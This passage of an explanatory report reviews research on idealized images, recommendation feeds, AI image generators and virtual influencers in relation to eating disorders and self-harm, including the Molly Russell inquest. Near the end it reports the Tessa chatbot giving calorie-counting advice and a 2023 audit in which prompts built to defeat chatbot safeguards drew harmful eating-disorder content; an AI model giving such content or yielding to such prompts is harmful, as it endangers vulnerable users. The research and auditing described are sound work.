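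None of this proves that dissatisfaction causes the illness. An anxious perfectionist might dislike her body at 15 and develop bulimia at 18 because of her anxiety, and dissatisfaction can also be the first symptom of an illness that has already begun. A stronger test is to change the attitude and see whether fewer people fall ill. This is possible with the Body Project, a programme in which young women criticize the thin ideal together. According to *Evaluating whether a peer-led dissonance-based eating disorder prevention program prevents onset*, participants developed binge-eating disorder 8% less often than the comparison groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the thin ideal seems to matter least for this disorder. The same paper cites success rate differences for internalization of the thin ideal of 0.16 for binge-eating disorder and 0.22 for bulimia. For overvaluation,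 which means judging one's worth by weight and shape, the figures were 0.36 and 0.42.

The evidence on anorexia is limited. Charrat, Massoubre and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review of prospective studies assessing risk factors to predict anorexia nervosa*, found only three studies designed to predict who would develop it, and two of those used the same sample. In one study, 11.1% of the thinnest sixth of women developed full or partial anorexia, compared with 0.3% of the rest. Among thin women who were also very dissatisfied with their bodies, 71.4% did, but the percentages imply that this group contained only about seven women. Charrat and colleagues concluded that there were not enough data to propose any predictive marker.

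### Comparison and disordered eating

*Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026), a meta-analysis, skips the middle of the chain and asks how closely comparing oneself with others goes together with disordered eating. It covers 305 studies and 126,702 people. The average association was 0.43 on a scale called Fisher's *z*, which statisticians use because correlations are awkward to average directly:

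*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

A *z* of 0.43 corresponds to an ordinary correlation (*r*) of about 0.41. Comparison therefore accounts for roughly 16% of the variation in symptoms between people, which is a lot for a single psychological habit.

The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. The statistic *Q* was above 20,000, but would have been about 1,150 if all the studies were measuring the same true correlation. The correlation was stronger for upward comparison, for comparisons about eating and in samples with more women.

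The correlation was also stronger when researchers used a questionnaire about comparing bodies, eating and exercise. People with eating disorders think about these subjects for much of the day, so the questionnaire may partly measure the illness itself. A correlation also doesn't show which factor causes the other, since someone who has begun to restrict her food has a new reason to look at what everyone else is eating.

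### Social media use in general

*The social media diet* (Dane and Bhatia, 2023), the broadest review of the field, covers 50 studies of people aged 10 to 24 in 17 countries, published up to July 2021. It is a scoping review, which describes the existing research without averaging the results. Dane and Bhatia trace three routes from social media to disordered eating: comparison, internalization and self-objectification, which is the habit of viewing one's own body as an outsider would. The links were stronger in girls, in heavier young people and in those who already worried about their bodies. Young people who knew more about how social media works, or who appreciated their own bodies, seemed better protected. Dane and Bhatia suggest a "self-perpetuating cycle of risk", in which existing worries strengthen the links that produce more worry.

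Their abstract states that social media use "leads to" body image concerns and eating disorders, which such studies can't establish. Its conclusion, that social media is a "plausible risk factor", is closer to the evidence. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review from June 2026, reports a study in which social media use predicted a later increase in adolescents' symptoms, partly through lower self-esteem. The review adds that such research can't support causal claims.

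A recurring problem in this research is that controlling for body image can hide harm that social media does by worsening it. *Association between social media use, social appearance anxiety, and eating disorder risk*, a survey of adolescents from October 2026, found a correlation of 0.224 between continuous social media use and eating disorder risk. The link disappeared once the researchers added anxiety about appearance and body image to the model, and they concluded that these psychological factors mainly drive the risk. But the link would also disappear if social media raised the risk by making people feel worse about their bodies. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

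### When the illness comes first

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is the cause. Here it would mean that people who are already ill look for images of thin bodies, so a survey finds that people who see such images are more often ill. There is good reason to think this happens. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive TikTok content, according to a review by Griffiths and colleagues.

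Recommendation feeds complicate the question because they respond to what users watch. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, examined 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting. They also contained about 44 times as many "toxic" videos, which promote eating disorders, though that ratio is probably so large because the healthy group received so few.

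The two groups spent about the same amount of time on TikTok. Those who were ill were only slightly more likely to "like" dieting videos or otherwise engage actively with them, but far more likely to receive them. In their later review, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the feed responds mainly to passive signals such as how long someone watches. If they are right, a patient who never presses "like" can still receive more dieting videos because she spends longer watching them. Pinterest's recommendation system, which learns largely from actions such as saves and clicks, may behave differently.

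Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports interviews from 2026 in which people with eating disorders similarly said they felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders. Some also found recovery content this way. In another interview study, cited in the TikTok review, young people said recovery videos gave way to more harmful ones. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, tested the whole loop statistically and found that people who engaged more with such content also received more of it, compared themselves more and had more symptoms. The researchers assumed the order of these steps in their model, since the data don't show which came first.

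Meta, the owner of Instagram, has found the same pattern in its own research. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) revealed an internal study marked not for distribution. "Eating disorder adjacent" content included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, contained explicit judgements about body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules did not ban these posts.

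The full Reuters story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, reports that Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Meta's researchers then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% among the others. A wider group of sensitive posts, including ones about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

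A strength of this study is that it did not rely on teenagers remembering what they had seen. However, Meta's researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad or whether teenagers who already felt bad were seeking them out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, called its methods robust. She thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and she noted that most of what people see comes through the feed rather than search. Meta also found that its existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. A company spokesman said the research showed Meta's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 it had halved the age-restricted content it showed to teenagers. By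 then, school districts were suing the company over harm to children, and state and federal authorities had investigated it.

Reverse causation doesn't clear the feed of blame. Suppose that each unit of vulnerability brings a person *b* extra units of exposure, and that each unit of exposure adds *c* units of vulnerability. A person who becomes one unit more vulnerable for some unrelated reason ends up worse by

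1 + *bc* + (*bc*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *bc*)

as long as *bc* is less than 1. If *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25, the result is 1.25, so the feed has made a problem it didn't start a quarter worse. If *c* is zero, the feed merely mirrors the illness. The studies of TikTok and Instagram are good evidence that *b* is well above zero. The harm depends on *c* too, and hardly anyone has measured that over time in people who are ill.

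### Images of self-harm

Self-harm should be considered separately because images of it, such as a picture of a wound, show the harmful act or its result. A picture of a slim woman at the beach is about eating disorders only if the viewer makes that connection.

*Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies and found evidence of harm in all of them. Viewers reported stronger urges to self-harm, competed over the severity of their injuries or came to think of self-harm as part of who they were. Nine of the studies also found benefits, including support from others and fewer urges. In one, Baker and Lewis analysed 89 posts in which members of an online self-injury community discussed its photographs. About 52% described the pictures as unhelpful and 45% as helpful, in some cases because they showed how bad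 self-injury can get. None of the 15 studies established whether viewing the images caused the reported harms or benefits.

The best-known longitudinal study, *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (2019) by Arendt, Scherr and Romer, surveyed 729 American adults aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart, in May and June 2018. More than 80% were women, according to Penn Today. People who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts a month later, and the link remained when the researchers took account of similar material from other sources. A month is a short follow-up, and people already at risk may have come across more of these images. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Arendt said that the effect of less graphic posts was still unknown, and that some might even help the people who post them.

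In *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026) surveyed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice over a year. They asked about websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme weight control, so the study covers text as well as images. Of the participants, 18.5% reported seeing such sites in both surveys. For each outcome, the researchers looked only at people who hadn't reported it in the first survey, and adjusted for depression, anxiety and other symptoms. The estimated chance of self-injury at the second survey was 25.7% for people with repeated exposure and 10.2% for people with none. For disordered eating, the figures were 11.7% and 5.3%.

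These differences are large, but the design leaves room for doubt. The self-injury question covered only the previous two weeks, so a person who had injured herself for years, but not in those two weeks, would count as a new case if she reported self-injury a year later. People in the repeated-exposure group reported their second exposure in the same survey as the outcome, so they may have visited the sites after their symptoms began.

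People who reported exposure only in the first survey provide a clearer test of whether exposure precedes harm. Their odds of later self-injury were 1.68 times those of unexposed people, but the confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 3.13, which is compatible with no effect. For websites about eating and weight control, exposure reported only in the first survey did predict later disordered eating, although that analysis was exploratory.

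Reverse causation also appears in these results. Participants who already had disordered eating at the first survey had almost twice the odds of repeated exposure. Among people who had visited a site, those who went because they knew nobody offline who could answer their questions had about two and a half times the odds of the other visitors. People who had found a site by accident were much less likely to report exposure again.

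### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm in November 2017, aged 14. She had been doing well at school before she developed a depressive illness. When the inquest ended in September 2022, Andrew Walker, the senior coroner for north London, named both her depression and "the negative effects of on-line content" in his conclusion.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Walker writes that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Some of the material romanticized self-harm, some discouraged young people from talking to people who might help, and some portrayed self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition from which nobody recovers. Walker found it likely that this material had harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal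 way".

Walker sent the report to Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter, among others. In his findings, he described the platforms together and didn't specify how much of the material came from Pinterest. His six concerns included the lack of age checks, the lack of content suited to a user's age, and the use of algorithms to supply content together with advertisements.

In its formal reply, *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest made five commitments for the end of 2023. It would develop ways to limit depressive content for teenagers, for instance by not offering "more like this" after a teenager viewed such a Pin. It would remove references to self-harm in artwork, memes and jokes, instead of only limiting their distribution as before. It would also hire an outside firm to test its moderation, consult mental health experts and keep working on age checks. Pinterest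 also reported that it had a list of more than 50,000 sensitive search terms and that in early 2022 it had removed about 15,000 boards containing 2.4 million Pins.

Pinterest conceded little on one of Walker's concerns. It wrote that users aged 13 to 17 could see the same content as adults, apart from targeted advertising and some information for teenagers. Its commitments concerned depression and self-harm, so they did not directly address idealized bodies.

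In Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, Molly's family praised Pinterest for engaging "sincerely and respectfully" with the inquest. But the Molly Rose Foundation, set up in her name, later called the platforms' responses "underwhelming and unsurprising" in *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*.

The family also said that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child". The legal finding was narrower, because an inquest in England establishes how a person died and may not decide civil liability. But the coroner did make a finding about cause, after hearing evidence about what one girl had seen.

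### Populations, patients and single cases

It is plausible that idealized images make eating disorders more common across a whole population, but the evidence is incomplete. A small, lasting rise in people's susceptibility would produce many extra cases, but nobody has shown that these images cause such a rise. Global estimates show that anorexia and bulimia have become more common since 1990, but social media is only one of many things that changed in that time, so a correlation between the two trends would be weak evidence that social media caused the increase.

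There is more reason to worry about people who are already ill or close to it. Blackburn and Hogg cite a study by Green in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr. The TikTok review describes a study of 78 young patients, 59% of whom said that TikTok lowered their self-esteem. Griffiths and colleagues found that people with eating disorders compared themselves with others on TikTok much more than healthy people did (*d* = 0.86). These findings rely on small samples and self-reports, and no ethics committee would let researchers show patients such videos for months. A trial that removed the videos from half the patients' feeds would raise fewer objections and come close to measuring *c*.

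In a single case, statistics can give only a starting point. If *p*₁ is the risk among people who saw the material and *p*₀ the risk among similar people who did not, the share of cases in the first group that would not otherwise have occurred is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

provided that the whole difference is causal and that the material protects nobody. With Mitchell and colleagues' figures for disordered eating, this is (11.7 − 5.3) / 11.7, or about 55%. If half the difference really reflects problems that the young people already had, the share falls to about 27%. A court that asked whether the websites had more likely than not caused one person's disordered eating could therefore answer either way, depending on an assumption that the study can't test.

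Evidence of what a person saw, when she saw it, how she was before and what she wrote about it can change the answer considerably. Walker had evidence of that kind. His question was also easier to answer, because material can contribute to a death in a more than minimal way even if nobody can say that the girl would have lived without it.

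## What do image generators add?

Image generators make it easy to produce pictures of idealized bodies and can add the viewer's own face to them. In the few experiments so far, AI-generated pictures of these bodies seem to lower women's satisfaction with their own bodies about as much as comparable photographs do. If further studies confirm this, the main concern is that generators change how many such pictures people see, how extreme the bodies are and whose bodies they show.

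### The default body

Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues prompted Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of male and female bodies, including athletes, and coded 300 of the images. The athletes were far more likely than the non-athletes to have very low body fat and highly defined muscles, according to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025). Images of women more often showed attractive faces, blond hair and revealing clothes such as swimsuits, while the men were more often shirtless and hyper-muscular. Most of the people were young and white, and none had a visible disability. When the prompt asked for an athlete without specifying sex, 90% of the images showed a male body.

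*How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) calls these body standards exaggerated and probably impossible. That may be right, but comparing generated athletes with generated non-athletes can't show how much the generators exaggerate, because real athletes are also leaner than other people. Comparing generated athletes with photographs of real ones would show this.

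The wording of the prompt matters in other tests as well. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) recounts that in 2024 The Washington Post asked the same three generators for a "beautiful woman". Every picture showed a thin woman, and only 2% of the women showed signs of ageing. Because the prompt specified "beautiful", these results show the ideal the generators had learned more than how they draw an ordinary woman.

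*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used plainer prompts and 66,240 images from four open models. Each prompt named one of 92 occupations, either alone, in a fitting scene or in an unrelated one. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of dancers were slim, and the same range of athletes were athletic. The share of dancers who were slim varied little across the three settings, by at most about eight percentage points in any model.

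To measure how uniform the pictures were, the researchers used a score called bias intensity:

bias intensity = 1 − *H* / log *n*

Here *n* is the number of possible labels for a feature, such as body type, and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the images are spread evenly across the labels. The score is 0 for an even spread and 1 if every image gets the same label. Across all occupations and features together, it rose from 0.452 with no scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes, but it didn't rise within single occupations. Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated scenes move images of different occupations towards a shared default.

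They also warn that a uniform result isn't necessarily a harmful stereotype; most professional dancers, for example, are slim. Another AI model labelled the images, but its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. All four generators came out before 2026, so the newest commercial ones may behave differently.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, linked being overweight with negative traits, including ones unrelated to body size. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, had people label its images. The labellers classed 7% of the people generated for positive traits such as "smart", "successful" and "fit" as overweight, compared with 29% for negative traits such as "ignorant" and "poor". They classed 92% of the people generated for positive traits as "average" and only 1% as "underweight", so this model's default wasn't extreme thinness.

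### Where the default comes from

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, largely taken from the web. People often choose to post or sell photographs in which somebody looks good. A stock photograph captioned "woman running on a beach" may well show a slim model, and the caption probably doesn't mention her build. A generator that reproduced these pictures faithfully would therefore give most runners slim bodies.

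Developers often then tune a generator towards pictures that people like. In a common method, raters choose between pairs of pictures, and a second model learns to give each picture a reward *r* that predicts their choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The developers adjust the generator to earn higher rewards without moving too far from what it first learned. In the ideal case, the new probability of producing a picture *x* is

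*p*_new(*x*) ∝ *p*_old(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

where a smaller β allows a bigger change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a generator's bodies are slim at first, that raters prefer the slim body in 60% of pairs, and that β is 0.2. After tuning, about 92% of the bodies are slim. A mild preference among raters has become something close to a rule.

Audits of finished generators can't show how much of the slimness comes from tuning and how much from the training pictures. Some evidence suggests that people like the idealized results. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-made headshots higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, Czech participants found AI-made nudes of women more attractive than real photographs, though many participants had volunteered for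 sexuality research and may not be typical. Raters with similar tastes would push a generator toward idealized images.

Training and tuning of this kind don't require a generator to show the ordinary variation in people's bodies. It usually produces each picture separately, without checking whether the set reflects the range of bodies in a population. If 92% of the bodies it produces are slim, all four pictures in a set will show slim bodies about seven times in ten. Users can ask for something else, but may not think to. According to SmarterArticles, Phillippa Diedrichs, a psychologist who studies body image, told the BBC that generators fall back on narrow standards of beauty unless someone deliberately prompts them to do otherwise.

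Developers can change which body types an image generator shows by default. *EquiSteer* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal signals during image generation, and tests whether it makes slim, average and heavy bodies appear more evenly across professions. The method reduced the imbalance by 62% in one generator and 42% in another, based on GPT-4o's labels, which agreed well with people's. An even split may not be the right target, since no real population is divided that way, but keeping the default is also a choice about which bodies users see.

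### What a photograph can't do

Image generators can produce pictures of people without a human model or an existing photograph, so the supply is practically unlimited. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Katy Bruchmann, who runs a laboratory on social comparison at Santa Clara University, says a company can cheaply hire an AI influencer to sell a drink in Brazil one night and a T-shirt in Tokyo the next day. She also describes a cycle in which virtual influencers copy very thin celebrities and real people then aim for the new standard. Porikli and Porikli raise a technical version of the same worry, that generated pictures will end up in the training data of later generators and amplify their biases. Both are predictions, and a developer could interrupt the second cycle by filtering its training data.

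A retoucher working on an advertisement starts with a real body and can narrow its waist a great deal, but an image generator can draw a waist and shoulders that no skeleton could have. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, participants found AI-made results of orthodontic treatment more attractive than real ones and struggled to tell them apart, although anatomy limits only the real treatment. People may likewise want to copy an AI-generated body because it looks attractive and is hard to tell from a real one. Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that she had seen girls as young as 12 ask how to get the bodies of very thin AI-generated people.

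Before-and-after pictures are even more specific, because they are presented as evidence of what a diet or a drug did. *Misrepresentation of semaglutide in social media* examined such pictures on Instagram and TikTok for semaglutide, a drug that people take to lose weight. The estimated probability that AI had modified a comparison averaged above 50%. This doesn't mean that AI had altered half of them, because the figure is an average of uncertain estimates and detection tools make mistakes. But even if only a fifth were altered, many viewers would be judging the drug by results it didn't produce.

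A generator can also produce images of people who resemble the viewer. Festinger's theory of social comparison holds that people prefer to compare themselves with others who are fairly similar. A fashion model may be a foot taller and ten years younger than the viewer, which gives the viewer a reason to dismiss the comparison. A generated woman can share the viewer's age, skin colour and hair, and differ only in being thinner. This resemblance could inspire some viewers, though it is more common for them to judge their own bodies more harshly by contrast.

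### Virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. Their owners control their looks, speech and life stories. *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising* gives the example of Rozy, a South Korean character who has promoted health supplements. Unlike pictures that an assistant makes on request, virtual influencers have a continuing identity that people can follow and grow attached to. Researchers can also match them with human influencers to test whether it matters that a body is artificial.

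The best comparison so far is an experiment by Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood*, reports that the researchers recruited 303 American women aged 18 to 74. One group saw 20 Instagram pictures of AI-generated influencers, another saw human influencers matched for hair, pose, visible skin and other features, and a third saw houses and interiors. The researchers didn't tell the women that some of the influencers were artificial.

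Women in both influencer groups were modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than women who had looked at houses. The influencer pictures did not appear to affect women's satisfaction with their faces or interest in cosmetic surgery, and age made no clear difference to how women responded to the two kinds of influencer. The comparison with houses shows that the AI-made people, and not just the questionnaire, caused some of the dissatisfaction.

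This is weaker evidence that artificial and human influencers have the same effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 100 women, and a simple comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Experiments with photographs suggest that the whole effect of idealized pictures is only about 0.3, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of influencer. It also matched artificial and human influencers with similar bodies, so if generators usually draw thinner bodies than human influencers have, it did not measure the harm from the extra thinness.

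Earlier studies conflict on whether human influencers do more harm than virtual ones. In a 2023 experiment that Dolan describes, participants who saw either kind became more anxious about their appearance than a control group, and the human influencer had the stronger effect. But each group saw only one influencer, and the experimenters said in advance that the virtual one was computer-generated, so the difference could reflect that knowledge or something about those two influencers. Another 2023 study, whose experiment had more than 400 participants, found that virtual influencers reduced followers' well-being at least as much as human ones.

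The setting of an image may matter too. In *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, Lin and Bi (2026) showed 174 women in the United States simulated posts by virtual influencers, varying the influencer's body shape and how wealthy her surroundings looked. The combination of the two affected how far the women adopted the ideal as their own. An image generator can produce wealthy surroundings as easily as a slim body, and a lifestyle platform has reasons to show both.

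### Does it help to know that the body is artificial?

In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram images of female content creators. The researchers told some of the women, chosen at random, about the role of AI. Body satisfaction fell in both groups on both measures (*p* < .001), and the size of the fall didn't differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .117 and .693). Trust in technology fell more steeply among the women who were told, which suggests that they had taken in the information but that it did little to protect their body satisfaction. The design can't rule out a small benefit from telling them.

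The study also cannot show how much harm the pictures did, because every participant saw AI-made women. There was no comparison group that saw photographs of real influencers or no pictures at all. Some of the fall may have come from participants answering questions about their bodies twice, as may also have happened in the TikTok experiment by Blackburn and Hogg. The experiment by Tian and colleagues makes it more likely that the pictures caused at least part of the fall.

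Brooke Bennett, one of the researchers, suggested to Axios why knowing that an image is artificial doesn't help. A woman may assume that other people don't know, and that they will expect her to look like that. This is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by telling some participants that everyone else knows too. A simpler possibility is that people compare themselves with a picture before thinking about where it came from.

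Kaplan's (2025) master's thesis, *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, compared AI-made images with real ones more directly. The 125 women each viewed one of four sets of pictures: real celebrities, AI-made celebrities, real travel scenes or AI-made travel scenes. Their body dissatisfaction didn't differ significantly between groups, but with only about 31 women in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It also didn't reproduce the usual difference between viewing celebrities and viewing scenery, so we can conclude very little from it about AI images.

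Another experiment bears on whether changing the default would help, but the only account of it, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, names no researchers and gives no effect sizes. Okaz reports that women aged 18 to 31 felt worse about their bodies after seeing AI-generated images of idealized women and better after seeing AI-generated images of women of varied sizes, even though a warning said the images were artificial. Earlier experiments with photographs did find the same pattern.

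### Pictures of the user, but thinner

Image editors can show users an idealized version of themselves. When an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a slimmer version of a photograph, the reporter still looked like the same person in the result, which had no obvious sign of editing. These tools can also make changes the user didn't request. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes getting back a picture with the dog and a different face. These two anecdotes don't show how often such changes happen.

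According to self-discrepancy theory, people feel distress when they think they fall short of the person they would like to be. The theory predicts harm from edited selfies that show users an idealized version of themselves. Advertisements have always supplied ideals, but an edited selfie shows the ideal with the user's own face, which may make it look attainable. For someone with an eating disorder, the image could serve as personalized thinspiration, and the software generates the thinner body without any information about what that person's body can safely sustain.

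The closest experimental evidence comes from beauty filters, which alter a face in real time. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants applied a slimming filter to themselves, watched another person use it, or used a filter that changed nothing. Those who slimmed their own image fared worst on measures that included wanting to lose weight, prejudice against fat people and preferring the filtered image to their real appearance. The filter mainly narrowed the face, so an edit that slims the whole body could have a stronger effect or a different one.

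*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviews research on AI-enhanced pictures of the self. Of 517 records screened from two databases, eight studies met the review's criteria. They covered photo filters, live video filters, three-dimensional avatars made from body scans, and cartoon avatars, but not assistants that redraw a person's whole body from a typed request. The samples were often unrepresentative, and apart from the filter experiment, few of the studies could provide evidence about cause.

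The harm in these studies was concentrated in idealized versions of the self. Among 536 people who used filters, those who used them to look ideal accepted themselves less, while those who used them to show their true self or to turn into something playful accepted themselves slightly more. People who already dislike their looks may choose the idealizing filters, so this doesn't show that the filters lowered self-acceptance. In another study, people who met an avatar that resembled them but was no slimmer identified with it more than with a generic one, and felt no worse about their appearance. A likeness may therefore be harmless in itself. These findings suggest that an assistant that shows users how a coat would look on them is less worrying if it doesn't alter their bodies.

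There is little research on children. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* (López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García, 2026) surveyed 302 children aged 6 to 12 in Mexico City and Guadalajara, all of whom used an app with AI filters, avatars or face editing at least once a week. Children who scored higher on a scale of exposure to such apps were less satisfied with their bodies (*r* = −0.42), which would account for about 18% of the variation in satisfaction. Satisfaction averaged 3.0 in the group with the least exposure and 2.1 in the group with the most.

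The correlation is large for this field, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it. The exposure scale measured how much children liked and identified with their AI-made images as well as how often they used the apps, so a high score partly reflects how a child already felt. The researchers didn't record total screen time, body mass index or whether puberty had begun, any of which could be related to both filter use and dissatisfaction. They also report that exposure level explained 9% of the variation in satisfaction, but their group averages and standard deviations imply about 17%.

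The main limitation is that each child was questioned only once, so the results can't show whether app use or dissatisfaction came first. A ten-year-old girl who already dislikes her face has an obvious reason to spend time on an app that changes it. Children whose parents supervised and discussed the apps were more satisfied (*r* = 0.31), but those parents may also have talked to their children more about other things.

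## How do assistants respond to requests about thinness and dieting?

Assistants now refuse most blatant requests for help maintaining an eating disorder, but they are less reliable when the danger depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to stay awake in the afternoon and someone who has an eating disorder may ask for a lighter lunch in the same words. Nearly all the tests use typed questions and answers, so there is much less evidence about assistants that reply with pictures.

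### Seven kinds of risky answer

Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, sorted the risks into seven categories after interviewing 15 experts on eating disorders, most of them clinicians or academic psychologists. Every category has extreme forms, but the mild ones are easier to overlook:

1. Generalized diet and health advice. Someone asks for a healthy breakfast, and the assistant recommends one with little sugar.
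2. Encouraging disordered behaviours. A user mentions that she skipped lunch again, and the assistant praises her discipline.
3. Helping to conceal symptoms. A user who is struggling wants a message telling her sister that nothing is wrong, and the assistant writes it.
4. Creating thinspiration. An assistant fills a board called "summer goals" with pictures of very slim women.
5. Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons. A user uploads a selfie, asks for a mark out of ten and gets a six.
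6. Promoting excessive focus on the body. A relaxation exercise tells the user to concentrate on her stomach.
7. Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders. Whenever someone asks for a picture of a patient, the assistant draws a thin young white woman.

The relaxation example is close to a real case. Brittany Matheson of Stanford's medical school was helping to develop digital tools for patients and had to warn the developers against exercises that mention the stomach, thighs or legs.

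Thinspiration covers more than pictures of slim bodies. Ashley Moskovich of Duke University pointed out that a picture of a larger person can have the same effect on someone who dreads looking like that. Winecoff and Klyman include idealized accounts of what somebody eats in a day. Stereotyped pictures of patients also do harm, because people who don't fit the stereotype, and their doctors, may not recognise the symptoms. Sharon Maxwell, an educator and activist, said routine advice to lose weight allows someone like her to go undiagnosed for 19 years.

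Developers' own categories have often been narrower. According to Winecoff and Klyman, the first AI safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons counted eating-disorder content only if it enabled, encouraged or endorsed deliberate self-harm, and explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. A model could therefore pass the benchmark even if it rated users' selfies out of ten.

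Winecoff and Klyman didn't measure how often assistants give any of these answers. They chose participants for their professional expertise rather than for having had an eating disorder, partly because they worried that discussing such conversations could upset patients. Patients might have included other items in the taxonomy.

### Why correct advice can do harm

Most of the advice in the first category is unobjectionable, and an assistant could copy it from a public health website. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Winecoff and Klyman that such an answer may follow the guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population". Guidelines describe what suits most people. Matheson gave the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia, who might otherwise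 eat nothing.

Even advice that suits a person can harm them because of how they read it. People with eating disorders often think in black and white and read "try to limit" as "never", and one of the experts said that people with anorexia may treat information about a normal diet as a set of rules. A disclaimer may not help, since the same habits of thought affect how they read it.

Assistants tend to answer questions about food literally, though such questions can also be about something else. Savannah Erwin, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of North Carolina, explained that a clinician whose patient demands to know why she needs so much food will usually avoid debating the amount. The clinician might say that the patient sounds uncertain about how to nourish herself, and ask what nourishing herself would mean to her. Clinicians can do this because they have the patient's history,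 tone of voice and body language, whereas an assistant often has only one typed sentence.

Dieting itself carries some risk. Nandini Datta, also at Stanford, said that casual dieting in children and adolescents can quickly escalate into extreme restriction. That fits the prevention trials that Yamamiya and Stice combined, in which restrictive eating predicted a later eating disorder better than body dissatisfaction did.

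The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. An assistant that refused to give any would avoid all these problems but fail people who want help with food shopping because their doctors have told them to lose weight.

### Tessa and the 2023 audit

The best-known failure involved ordinary dieting advice. Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people struggling with eating disorders. It was well received at first, but after more than a year it began advising users on how to lose weight. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that Tessa recommended counting calories. NEDA shut it down in 2023.

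NEDA said that it had commissioned Tessa as a chatbot limited to prewritten replies, and that the technology provider had replaced these with a generative model without telling the charity (Winecoff and Klyman). If that is right, the clinicians who approved Tessa's replies had not approved the product that patients were using. Any platform that buys its model from another company runs a similar risk whenever the supplier updates it.

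A few weeks later, in June 2023, CCDH's researchers tested six popular tools with requests based partly on posts in eating-disorder forums. They gave 20 prompts to each of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI), then repeated them in versions designed to defeat the chatbots' safeguards. Another 20 prompts went to each of three image generators. The headline figure, harmful content for 41% of prompts, combines all three parts:

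(14 + 40 + 19) / 180 = 41%

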